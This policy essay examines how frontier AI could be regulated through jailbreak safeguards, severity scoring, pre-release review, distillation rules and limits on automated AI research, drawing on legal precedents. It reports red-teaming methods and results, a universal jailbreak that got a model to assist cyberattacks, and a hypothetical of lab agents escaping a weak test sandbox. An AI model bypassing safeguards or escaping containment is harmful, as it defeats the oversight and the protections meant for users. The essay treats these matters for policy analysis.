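Suppose customers send a model 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. A classifier catches 99 per cent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. These figures are invented to illustrate the trade-off between catching harmful requests and wrongly flagging harmless ones.

| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
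| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Blocked | 990 | 19,980 |
| Allowed | 10 | 979,020 |

Fewer than one in twenty of the requests the classifier blocks are harmful. Harmless requests are so much more common than harmful ones that even a small error rate leads it to block many of them by mistake.

Now suppose the developer widens the safety margin, so that the classifier catches 99.9 per cent of the harmful requests but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the harmless ones. It misses 1 harmful request instead of 10, but blocks 49,950 harmless ones instead of 19,980. Blocking almost 30,000 more harmless requests to stop nine more harmful ones could be worthwhile if each harmful request might lead to a hospital shutdown, but not if it would only reveal a flaw that any other model would find.

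A regulator could easily miss how many of a classifier's blocks are false alarms. On a test of 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests, the first classifier would block 495 of the harmful ones and only 10 of the harmless ones. About 98 per cent of its blocks would be correct, compared with less than 5 per cent in the example above. A rule that limits false alarms therefore needs a test whose mix of harmful and harmless requests resembles real use.

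The 99 per cent figure also applies to a single request, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, 100 attempts would give about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, since a classifier that blocks one version of a request will probably block a similar one. A developer can also notice the repeated failures and close the account. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days partly so that it can investigate jailbreaks. A high block rate therefore protects more if the developer also watches for people who keep trying.

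### Why "no jailbreaks" can't be the rule

A rule forbidding all jailbreaks would be simple to write, but probably no lab could comply. Kumari reports in *Explained* that Anthropic's earlier Constitutional Classifiers reduced the success rate of 10,000 jailbreak prompts from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. That is a large improvement, but about 440 still worked. A lab could get closer to zero by blocking anything to do with computer security, but that would also stop defenders from using the model for security work.

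An inspector also couldn't confirm that a model has no jailbreaks, because a failed search shows only that a jailbreak is hard to find with the methods the testers used. FAR.AI, an AI security nonprofit, tested four frontier models in July and found no universal jailbreak in either Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. But according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, someone has found a universal jailbreak that got Sol to assist with cyberattacks.

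FAR.AI's results are more useful as a measure of how hard. Its testers collected more than 60 publicly documented techniques and combined them into 1,500 attacks on each model, across areas including biological weapons and cyberattacks. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives these results:

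| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Approximate cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | More than $14,200 |

This is strong evidence against the sceptic's second premise as it applies to jailbreaks. In July 2026 only some labs were vulnerable to cheap universal jailbreaks, though every lab may be vulnerable to narrow ones. Two of the four models would have failed a rule requiring them to withstand $1,000 worth of this kind of attack. The rule would not have halted the field, and the labs that failed could have copied existing defences. FAR.AI has published a *Minimal Standard for Safeguards* on roughly this principle, and says that passing it doesn't make a model secure.

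A legislator who wanted to turn such a test into law would have to settle several things:

- Which requests count as harmful. A test made up of things any search engine can answer would tell a regulator very little.
- How much a jailbreak has to unlock. FAR.AI's limit of three quarters is one possible answer, but a jailbreak that unlocks half the requests in an area could still be very dangerous.
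- How much money, time and access the tester gets. Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, has found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.
- What kind of attack the tester uses. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did badly in FAR.AI's test, but two newer Google models were the best in Gray Swan's test of malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads.
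- How many harmless requests the safeguards may block. Without a limit, a lab could pass by making its model useless for security work.
- What happens after a failure. The lab might get a deadline for a fix, have to restrict access to known customers, or have to suspend the model.

Someone would also have to keep the test up to date, because labs can train their classifiers against any published list of attacks. After a while, passing would mostly show that a lab had done this. A regulator could keep some attacks secret and replace them regularly, but it would need people who are good at inventing new ones.

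Under a rule like this, the Amazon finding alone would probably not have led to a suspension, because it seems to have been narrow and, on Anthropic's evidence, unlocked nothing new. A regulator could have asked for a fix by a deadline while the model stayed on the market.

### Scoring how bad a jailbreak is

Anthropic drew a similar conclusion from the dispute. When it announced Fable's return, it proposed that the industry agree on a way to score jailbreaks, and said it had begun work on one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) explains that the proposal was modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate the severity of software flaws. These scores help companies decide which flaws to fix first.

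The proposal has four parts. Capability gain measures how much more an attacker can do with the jailbreak than with existing tools. Breadth measures how many harmful tasks the jailbreak works on. The other two parts measure how much effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack and how easily an attacker could get the technique.

In a July draft, Anthropic combined these into five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), each several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise a level if they think it understates the danger, but can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets level 0 without further scoring.

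The latest version of this approach is the Jailbreak Rating Framework from the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The forum released version 1.0 in November and is taking comments until 21 December. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, Tom's Hardware calls Anthropic's draft strikingly similar, though it couldn't confirm that Anthropic helped write the forum's version. The forum uses much the same four factors and scores each from 0 to 3. Capability gain again matters most and limits how high or low the overall rating can be. A jailbreak scores 3 on this factor if it makes the model about as useful for cyberattacks as it would be without safeguards, and 0 if it adds nothing to what existing models and tools can do. The forum advises against relying on the framework before the comment period ends.

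The comparison with existing tools is the most important choice in both versions. Anthropic illustrates it with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have scored high, but one that did so today would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

This is fair to a single lab. If eight other models can write the same exploit, suspending the ninth does little to protect anyone and takes a useful tool away from defenders. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would presumably get level 0. Anthropic designed the scale just after losing access to its own product over that finding, so a lenient rating isn't surprising, but the reasoning is sound regardless of who benefits from it.

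Comparing a model's capabilities with those of other available models works much less well for a danger that all the labs share. If five labs each have a model that can be jailbroken to help with a new kind of attack, an assessor who looks at the first will find that the other four offer the same help and conclude that the capability gain is zero. The result is the same for every model. By this test, none of the labs has an urgent problem, even if no attacker could get this help from anyone a year earlier. Each lab's good score depends on the other four leaving their models unfixed.

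One careless company can also lower every other lab's score without any lab having improved its safeguards. If it publishes the weights of a capable model, users can strip out the safeguards, and the unprotected model then counts as an existing tool. The same might happen if users can jailbreak a model like Grok 4.5 for $58, unless the framework excludes competitors' jailbroken models.

The forum says that a score of zero doesn't make a jailbreak harmless, and Anthropic's draft lets assessors raise a level at their discretion. But a regulator shouldn't have to depend on labs using that discretion against themselves. It could keep two scores instead. The first, for decisions about one lab, would compare the jailbreak with everything available today. The second, for industry-wide rules, would compare it with the tools available on a fixed date, or with what an attacker could do without any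 frontier model. A shared weakness would stay serious on the second score until the labs fixed it, and the regulator could give them all the same deadline.

Neither framework is a safeguard rule yet. Each rates a jailbreak already found and doesn't measure how hard the next one will be to find. Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary mitigations immediately for the most severe class of jailbreak, but a score has no legal consequences unless a government attaches some.

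### Executive Order 14409 and the secret framework

On 2 June, a week before Fable's launch, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It directed a group led by the National Security Agency to develop a general framework under which developers would give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary because an executive order can't create new legal duties unless a law authorizes them.

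The framework was due in early August. The vetting would cover only top-tier products from American developers, according to a Politico report cited by Semafor. Semafor also reports that the White House discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but doesn't plan to publish the details. Outsiders therefore don't know which capabilities trigger a review, what evidence counts or what a model has to do to pass.

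Meanwhile, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through an informal version of this process. OpenAI held back the general release of the model family, which includes Sol, and gave access in stages for two weeks. Techzine thought what happened to Fable had scared the company. De Mooy says the episode left basic questions open, such as when the 30 days begin, what would justify an extension, and what happens when time runs out. The process has also produced a list of roughly 100 organisations with approved access, but nobody has published the criteria for inclusion.

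Semafor's less worrying explanation for the secrecy is that the government has little to hide yet. The science of AI safety is immature, private companies have most of the expertise, and the framework's practical use may be to give the government a head start on new cyber capabilities. That may well be true, but then a model's passing the review would give the public very little evidence about whether it is safe.

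There are good reasons to keep part of the framework secret. A lab that knew the exact test questions could train its safeguards to pass them, and a detailed list of dangerous capabilities might help an attacker. But De Mooy, who considers pre-release review reasonable in principle, points out that export law has dealt with this problem for decades. The government published the encryption strength or computer performance at which its rules applied, and kept its assessment methods classified.

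She proposes something similar for AI that would not reveal the tests. The government would publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review and set a time limit for it. After that limit, the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power to stop it. Each review would end in one of a few defined outcomes, with written reasons and a right of appeal, and the government would publish yearly figures on how many models it had reviewed and what it decided.

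### Selective enforcement

The order against Anthropic had little of this. It was the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Its legal basis was also uncertain. Export control experts told Reuters that the regulations don't cover remote access, which is how customers use a model like Fable. Reddie similarly argues that it isn't clear what is being exported, because the models stay in the United States while people abroad use them through the cloud.

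The greater danger is that officials could use a power like this against companies they dislike. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. No public evidence links this dispute to the Fable decision, but without published criteria the government can't easily show that the two were unrelated.

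Other models have been jailbroken too. FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro a month after Fable's return, and the jailbreak of Sol led it to help with cyberattacks. Yet the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, mentioned export controls on only one frontier company in its October review of the government's use of its powers.

There could be a good reason for treating the labs differently. A jailbreak matters more if the model behind the safeguards is more dangerous, and Anthropic itself said Mythos 5 was the best at finding and exploiting flaws. A regulator could reasonably suspend only the most capable models after a serious bypass, but it would have to state that rule beforehand and apply it to the next lab whose model reached the same level.

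Emil Michael, the vice chair of the White House's task force on super intelligence, has suggested a different test. According to Cato, he said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that doesn't "cooperate". Cato worries that a president could use such a vague standard to punish a company for political reasons, for instance by calling its model too "woke". Voluntary agreements don't remove this worry, since a company may sign one out of fear of what will happen if it refuses.

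In the Fable case, the government acted against one lab and soon withdrew the action, much as the sceptic would expect. But the sceptic's third premise is about a rule that every lab breaks, and there was no written rule here, so the case is better evidence of what happens when officials act without one. Anthropic has asked for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers, and says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

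Unpredictable enforcement can also weaken safeguards. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable model is back* that after the suspension many more American businesses were talking about open models, which no government order can immediately shut down. The most capable open models are Chinese, and anyone who runs one can remove its classifiers.

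## Distillation and automated AI research: restricting a use when the method is ordinary

American labs complain that some Chinese models are partly copies of their own, made by distillation (training one model on another's outputs). But these labs also distil their own models, so a ban on the method would restrict them too.

AI systems that do AI research raise a similar problem. Many people fear a model that builds its own successor, but fixing a bug in a lab's training code is ordinary work, and both jobs are mostly writing code. A rule would have to restrict one use of the method without restricting the others. If such a rule is possible, the sceptic's second premise is wrong about these techniques, because a definition could cover the restricted use whatever a lab calls it, without also covering what every frontier lab does.

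### How distillation works

To distil a model, a developer sends many prompts to that model, the "teacher", and trains another model, the "student", to produce similar answers. The teacher can also write practice tasks for the student, or grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. None of this requires the teacher's weights, so anyone who can prompt the teacher can do it.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation a legitimate and widely used training method. Frontier labs routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models for customers. A law against training one model on another's outputs would therefore ban this practice too.

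### The complaints of 2026

In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude to improve their own models. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Since Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, the labs allegedly went through services that resell access using networks of fake accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers.

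The campaigns used about 24,000 accounts, with an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which wouldn't necessarily look suspicious for any one customer. The number of exchanges is also a poor guide to what a lab learned from them. DeepSeek ran the smallest campaign, but it asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade answers against a rubric. Both are directly useful for training a reasoning model.

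Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in this, and its account doesn't measure how much the outputs improved the Chinese models. But Johnson (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that OpenAI, Google and the US government have made similar complaints. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, also says federal investigations found that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest outputs. China rejects the accusations.

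American companies' own conduct makes it harder to say exactly what is wrong with copying. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a report that Thinking Machines, an American AI company, used several models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data. Media organisations and artists are also suing American labs for training on their work without permission. A law that protected a model's outputs more strongly than the books and articles it was trained on would need justification.

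### What makes copying improper

The Trump administration promised a crackdown in April. A House bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283), would have the government identify Chinese and Russian entities that use "improper query-and-copy techniques" on American models. The government could then consider adding them to the Commerce Department's blacklist or imposing sanctions, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. Congress had not passed the bill by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) was still urging it to do so in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

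Another bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, came out in October. It would direct NIST, the standards institute, to write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks by entities from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. Johnson reports that NIST would first have to define such an attack and distinguish it from the sharing among developers of open models.

Both bills limit their coverage by country, so they don't reach American labs' everyday work. But a company's location doesn't determine whether its methods are improper. The same fake accounts would be just as dishonest if a company in California had opened them. The definition could instead depend on whether the model's owner gave permission, whether the copier lied to get access, or how much it copied. These tests would treat some common cases differently.

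| Conduct | Rule requiring the owner's permission | Rule against deceptive access | Limit on the amount copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lab distils its own model | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden above the limit, unless exempt |
| A lab copies a rival through thousands of fake accounts | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden, if someone can link the accounts |
| A lab buys logs of customers' conversations with a rival's model | Forbidden, if the rule binds buyers | Probably allowed | Forbidden above the limit |
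| A lab trains on an open model whose licence allows it | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden above the limit |
| A researcher trains a small model on a few hundred answers | Depends on the owner's terms | Allowed | Allowed |

A rule requiring the model owner's permission comes closest to addressing the companies' complaint, but it would give their terms of use the force of law. An owner could then forbid research it disliked or shut out every competitor. A rule against deception would leave less to the owner's discretion. It would cover the campaigns Anthropic describes, and a lab training on another's model couldn't avoid it by renaming its training method, because the method isn't part of the offence.

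Purchased logs are the main gap in a rule against deception. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers have been buying records of conversations that other people had with AI models through legitimate accounts. The buyer never lied to the model's owner or agreed to its terms. A legislature could forbid companies to buy logs they know the seller had no right to sell, much as the law treats stolen goods, but enforcing the ban would require proving what the buyer knew.

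A limit on quantity works best as an addition to one of the other rules. It would exempt the researcher who collects only a few hundred answers, but it would need to count answers across all the accounts a company controls, or the copier could open more accounts.

### Proving a breach

A single request is rarely enough to identify distillation. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully, which any business might send. Anthropic found it suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrived through hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

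Anthropic used internet addresses, payment methods, timing and request metadata to work out who was behind the accounts. Some of this data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In MiniMax's case, Anthropic could also compare the traffic with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

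If accurate, this is good evidence of who collected the outputs. Proving that a lab then trained on them is harder. The best proof would be the lab's own training records, which an American regulator is unlikely to get from a company in China. A rule against deceptive access avoids this problem because the breach happens when the outputs are collected. But the logs belong to the company making the complaint, so a regulator would need to examine the originals before penalising anyone.

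So a legislature can define the wrongful kind of distillation and leave the ordinary kind alone, but it is less clear whether this would make AI much safer. Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. But the House Homeland Security Committee reports that users can strip the safeguards from the latest open model of Zhipu, another Chinese developer, for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Removing them would be just as easy if Zhipu had trained the model without copying anyone. A distillation rule might delay such models, but it wouldn't stop users from removing their safeguards once they exist.

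### Why automated research has no obvious starting line

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the use of AI to build better AI, which can then build better AI still. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and says that "we are not there yet". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive prefers to call RSI a broad spectrum. At the mundane end, AI companies have used models for years to speed up calculations on their chips and write code for filtering data.

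A ban on the whole spectrum would therefore have put every frontier lab in breach years ago. A ban on only the far end would affect nobody today, and might come too late to help once a lab got there. Finding a point in between is difficult, and the labs' own figures don't help much.

Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its codebase in May. That is weak evidence of who directs the work, because the figure would be 100 per cent if engineers made every important decision and had Claude write all the code. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, thinks the growing share of AI-written code suggests only that the technology is helpful.

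Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Humans still supervise the work that Claude leads, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

Both figures are self-reported. The best outside evidence comes from METR, an evaluation group, which published a study of Anthropic in November after an 11-week investigation. The study found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, mainly as an assistant to researchers who remained in control. But the study used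 Anthropic's own version of a capability index, and the company redacted much of the evidence.

Staff told METR that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. If that were literally true, one might expect progress to more than double, though something else may be holding the research back. Regulators would be unwise to base a legal threshold on a poll of employees.

A threshold on speed would also give a different result from a threshold on autonomy, because a lab can go much faster while people still make the main decisions. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks that Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" line in its own safety policy, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, notes in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid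 Slowdown Calls* (2026) that METR doesn't think AI can yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

### One model, three rules

Suppose a lab finishes training a frontier model and, twenty days later, starts using it to improve the code that will train the next one. The model proposes changes, tests them in small training runs and keeps those that help its successor learn more from the same amount of computing. An engineer reads a summary every Friday and approves the changes.

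Something close to this already happens. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* quotes OpenAI as saying that its team used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to improve the training of later versions. This example is neither mundane nor fully autonomous, so it is a useful test of which uses a rule restricts.

Amodei wants a law that would act as a speed limit by making labs wait before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the next ones. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could extend it. The work in the example would be illegal on day 20 but legal once the wait was over, even with the same engineer reading the same summary.

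The rule therefore limits how fast the loop can run, but not how much of it a lab may automate. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Amodei says elsewhere that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would have little strategic downside and could make AI much safer, and he compares it to Cold War limits on missiles. A wait also gives the lab time to find out whether a model is trustworthy before that model influences its successor.

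The effect of a 90-day wait would depend on how often a lab trains new models. METR learned that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October. If each had counted as significantly more capable, the wait would have kept the July model out of capability research until October, around the time the third was ready. The lab could have kept using its older models, so research would have slowed but not stopped.

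Anthropic has voluntarily begun a weaker version, with a 14-day wait that doesn't apply to safety and security work. This version would allow the example, since day 20 falls after the wait ends. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if dangerous superintelligence is six generations away, six such waits would delay it by 84 days. That assumes the lab makes no other progress during the waits, which is generous to Anthropic.

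The wording also leaves room for evasion. Anthropic's 14 days start when training ends, but OpenAI used early versions of a model it was still training. A lab could do the same and say the wait hadn't begun. It could also release improvements in small steps and claim that none was significant. A law would need to cover unfinished versions and compare each model with the last one that went through a wait.

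**Human direction.** A legislature could instead allow automated research at any time, as long as a person directed it. Amodei describes the extreme case as one without "any human intervention and understanding", and requiring intervention would have quite different effects from requiring understanding. The engineer in the example intervenes every Friday, but if the model has made 400 changes and she spends an hour on them, she has 9 seconds for each and can hardly understand them.

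A law that required only a signature would allow the example and almost anything else. Requiring the engineer to understand each change would slow the lab to the speed at which people can read, which would remove much of both the benefit and the danger of automation. A compromise might require a named person to choose the goals, approve each large training run, and be able to explain the most important changes to an inspector. This is a reasonable rule, but a lab could satisfy it on paper by having a model write the explanations.

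**Restricted research.** A published draft of an international treaty is much broader. It restricts any improvement to the methods of creating frontier models that would make the models more capable or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. The example clearly falls under this restriction because the model's changes make training more efficient, and it would do so even if the engineer had written every line herself.

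The treaty covers AI research by people as well as by AI systems, so it doesn't need to define when research becomes too automated. It also covers new approaches beyond machine learning, methods for training across scattered or consumer hardware, and better AI chips. An international body would classify each kind of restricted research as either controlled (monitored) or banned. Countries couldn't fund, teach or publish banned research. The body could also change the definitions and move the boundary between the two classes as the technology developed.

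The treaty deliberately adopts the sceptic's second premise. Its definition is hard to evade because it covers what all frontier labs do, and this breadth suits the treaty's purpose of stopping research that advances the frontier. Someone who thinks further progress is likely to be catastrophic could accept such a broad definition. But it is far too broad for a government that wants safer AI research to continue, since it would also cover a graduate student's method for running models on less electricity. The power to reclassify research could fix such cases, but the international body would then have to make the difficult decisions.

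The speed limit seems the best of the three for a government that wants to slow automated research without stopping it. It would apply to every frontier lab, but they could comply because they would only have to delay one use of each new model. Also requiring human direction would be useful because that rule would still apply after the delay. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, would hold off on restrictions for now. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which they wrote with several colleagues, proposes setting thresholds for when automated research is likely to pose severe risks. A lab that crossed one would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer.

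### What an inspector could observe

For distillation, permission is the easiest marker to check, because contracts, licences and account records show who had a right to use a model. Permission is less useful for automated research, since a lab doesn't need anyone's permission to use its own model.

Scale is also fairly easy to observe. For distillation, an inspector can count exchanges across linked accounts. For automated research, the inspector could check how much computing time the lab gives to jobs the new model runs, and how many experiments the model starts without a person's approval. These numbers don't show whether the research is dangerous, but they would help the inspector decide where to look.

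A lab's systems can also record signs of autonomy, such as whether a person or a model proposed a change, who approved it, and how long the approval took. A reviewer who approves 400 changes in an hour is probably directing little of the work. According to Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism*, the AI safety group Apollo Research has called for reports to the government on how much of the research loop labs have automated. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reports that a blueprint a frontier developer published in June would have CAISI, the government's testing centre, measure recursive self-improvement. Either proposal would need a standard measure, so that labs couldn't each choose the most flattering one.

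Purpose is the hardest to observe. A change that makes training more stable may help a lab build both a safer model and a more capable one, and the lab can describe it as safety work or capabilities work. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety research during its 14-day wait. Amodei says in his essay that an evaluator could judge this, but he doesn't say that anyone will check the 14 days or record which jobs used the new model.

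An inspector could avoid some of these arguments by checking how the model's work was later used. If the new model wrote code during the waiting period and that code later helped train a more capable successor, the lab used the model to improve its successor, whatever purpose the lab stated at the time. The inspector could trace this through the code's history if the lab labels what its models write. A law could still exempt safety fixes but require the lab to disclose them and show why they were necessary.

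This would require records from inside the lab, some of which are commercially valuable. McCandlish says Anthropic redacted METR's report partly because details of what is speeding up Anthropic's research could help others go faster. A regulator would have to see such details, though it could keep them secret.

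## What common practice counts for in law

A lab that left out a precaution can say in its defence that its competitors left it out too. The sceptic goes further in the third premise, claiming that common practice limits what a government can enforce.

Other industries have made the same argument, and common practice has played three roles in the resulting law. Companies have offered it as a defence after an accident. Legislatures have made the practice of the best companies a minimum for the rest. Sometimes a government has wanted to change the common practice itself.

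### Tugs without working radios

In March 1928 the tugs Hooper and Montrose left Virginia heading north, each towing three barges of coal. A gale caught them off New Jersey, and each lost a barge. One issue in the lawsuits that followed was whether the tugs should have had working radios to receive the weather forecasts that a government station broadcast twice a day. Four other tugs had left at about the same time and taken shelter on the way, and three of their captains testified that they had heard the forecasts by radio. The captains of the Hooper and the Montrose owned radios too, but one was practically useless and the other was a home-made set that didn't work well.

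Although no statute required tugs of this kind to carry radios, the trial judge in *The T.J. Hooper*, Coxe (1931), found a tug owner at fault for not supplying them, because they were almost universal. One captain had testified that 90 per cent of coastal tugs carried radios.

On appeal, Hand (1932), in *The Tj Hooper*, reached the same result from the opposite view of the facts. He found that only one company supplied its tugs with radios, so there was no general custom, but this didn't excuse the owner. Hand wrote that common practice in a trade is usually reasonable, but that the whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Courts ultimately decide what is required, and some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

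That last statement goes further than the case required. Some tugs had radios and some didn't, so Hand needed to say only that the careful ones were right. Later courts have applied his reasoning to practices closer to universal. Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper*, a list of decisions that cite the case, includes *Helling v. Carey*, a 1974 Washington State case. Eye doctors there didn't routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma, and the court held that following the profession's standard practice was no defence.

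The tug case was also easy in some ways. A good radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, and both captains admitted at some point that they would probably have taken shelter if they had heard a forecast. The court had unusually good evidence from the other tugs of what a careful captain would have done.

Hand's principle defeats a defense of common practice only where a better precaution was available. If a lab's agents broke out of a badly sealed test environment, the lab could hardly defend itself by showing that its competitors' environments were just as weak, because better ones were available at a modest cost, as the radio was. The principle wouldn't help much against a lab whose model fell to a narrow jailbreak, because no lab has a safeguard that stops them all.

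The ruling didn't halt the towing business either. It made the tug owner share the cost of the losses with the barge owner, whose barges had also been unfit for the voyage. Liability lets an industry keep operating, but compensation can come late. The appeal court ruled more than four years after the barges sank. Compensation also does little good if the harm is too large for any company to pay for.

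### A minimum taken from the best performers

In the two decades before 1990, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set national standards for only seven hazardous air pollutants. The law required it to protect public health with an ample margin of safety, so it had to work out how much of each pollutant people could safely breathe. In 1990 Congress told the agency to start by finding out how little the cleanest plants emit, which was easier to determine.

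Section 112(d) of the Clean Air Act, in the U.S. Code, sets the minimum as follows:

- A new plant must do at least as well as the best-controlled similar plant.
- In a category with 30 or more existing plants, the standard for them must be at least as strict as the average that the best-performing 12 per cent achieve.
- In a category with fewer than 30, it must be at least as strict as the average of the best five.

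When the EPA sets the minimum for larger categories of plants, it leaves out those that only recently reached the strictest level of control, so a few early adopters don't immediately raise the minimum for everyone else.

The averages are only a starting point. The EPA must require the greatest reduction it considers achievable, taking cost into account, which can mean a complete ban on the emissions. It must also review each standard at least every eight years.

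An advantage of this kind of minimum for AI is that at least one lab would already meet it when the regulator set it, because at least one lab in any group does as well as the group's average or better. But the method was designed for industries with many plants, and there are only a handful of frontier labs.

Suppose there are five labs, and a regulator measures how often each one's safeguards fail a set of tests. These figures are invented.

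| Lab | Tests failed | Standard of 8% (average of all five) | Standard of 3% (average of the best two) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | Passes | Passes |
| B | 4% | Passes | Fails |
| C | 5% | Passes | Fails |
| D | 9% | Fails | Fails |
| E | 20% | Fails | Fails |

If a legislature copied the Clean Air Act word for word, the regulator would base the standard on the best five labs, which here means all of them. The standard would be 8 per cent, and three labs would pass. If the regulator used only the best two, the standard would be 3 per cent and only Lab A would pass, leaving the market with one supplier instead of three.

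Lab B fails the stricter standard even though its own result helped to set it. The average of two different results always lies between them, so the second-best lab always fails at first, however good its safeguards are. The rule makes sense only if Lab B gets time to improve from 4 per cent to 3.

With so few labs, any one of them can also move the standard. If Lab E worsened and failed 40 per cent of the tests, the average of all five would rise to 12 per cent, and Lab D would pass without improving. Averaging only the best labs prevents this, but it gives those labs a reason not to do too well, or at least not to show the regulator their best results.

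The most serious problem with judging labs against their average is that it misses weaknesses they all share. If every lab failed 20 per cent of the tests, the average failure rate would be 20 per cent and they would all pass. Rating a jailbreak by comparing it with what other labs' models allow has the same flaw. The EU code partly avoids this because its "state of the art" wording requires more than the labs already do.

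The Clean Air Act deals with weaknesses shared across an industry in a second stage of regulation. Within eight years of setting the first standard, the EPA has to consider how much risk remains. If the emissions can cause cancer and still add more than a one-in-a-million lifetime risk for the person most exposed, the EPA must set a further standard, regardless of what the best plants have achieved. A similar second stage would be useful for AI, but nobody can yet estimate the risk from a frontier model nearly that precisely.

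### Export controls on hacking tools

The tug case and the Clean Air Act both concern companies that do too little. It is harder to restrict something that honest professionals do every day. In December 2013 the 41 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses, tried to do this with hacking tools.

They agreed to control exports connected with "intrusion software", which is roughly software designed to get past a device's defences and then take its data or run outside instructions on it. The drafters tried to be careful by listing only the systems designed to create, deliver or operate intrusion software and the technology needed to develop such software, not the software itself. The definition also left out debuggers and some other tools that programmers use to study software.

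The European Union adopted the controls in October 2014, according to Export Law Blog's *BIS Finally Releases Proposed Cybersecurity Rules* (2015). The US Commerce Department published its own proposal on 20 May 2015. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), the department acknowledged that the controls covered products companies use to test their networks for weaknesses. They also covered unpublished research on software flaws and how to exploit them. An exporter would have needed a licence for every country except Canada, with almost no exceptions. Officials would normally have refused a licence for anything that supported "zero-day" attacks, which exploit flaws the software's maker doesn't know about.

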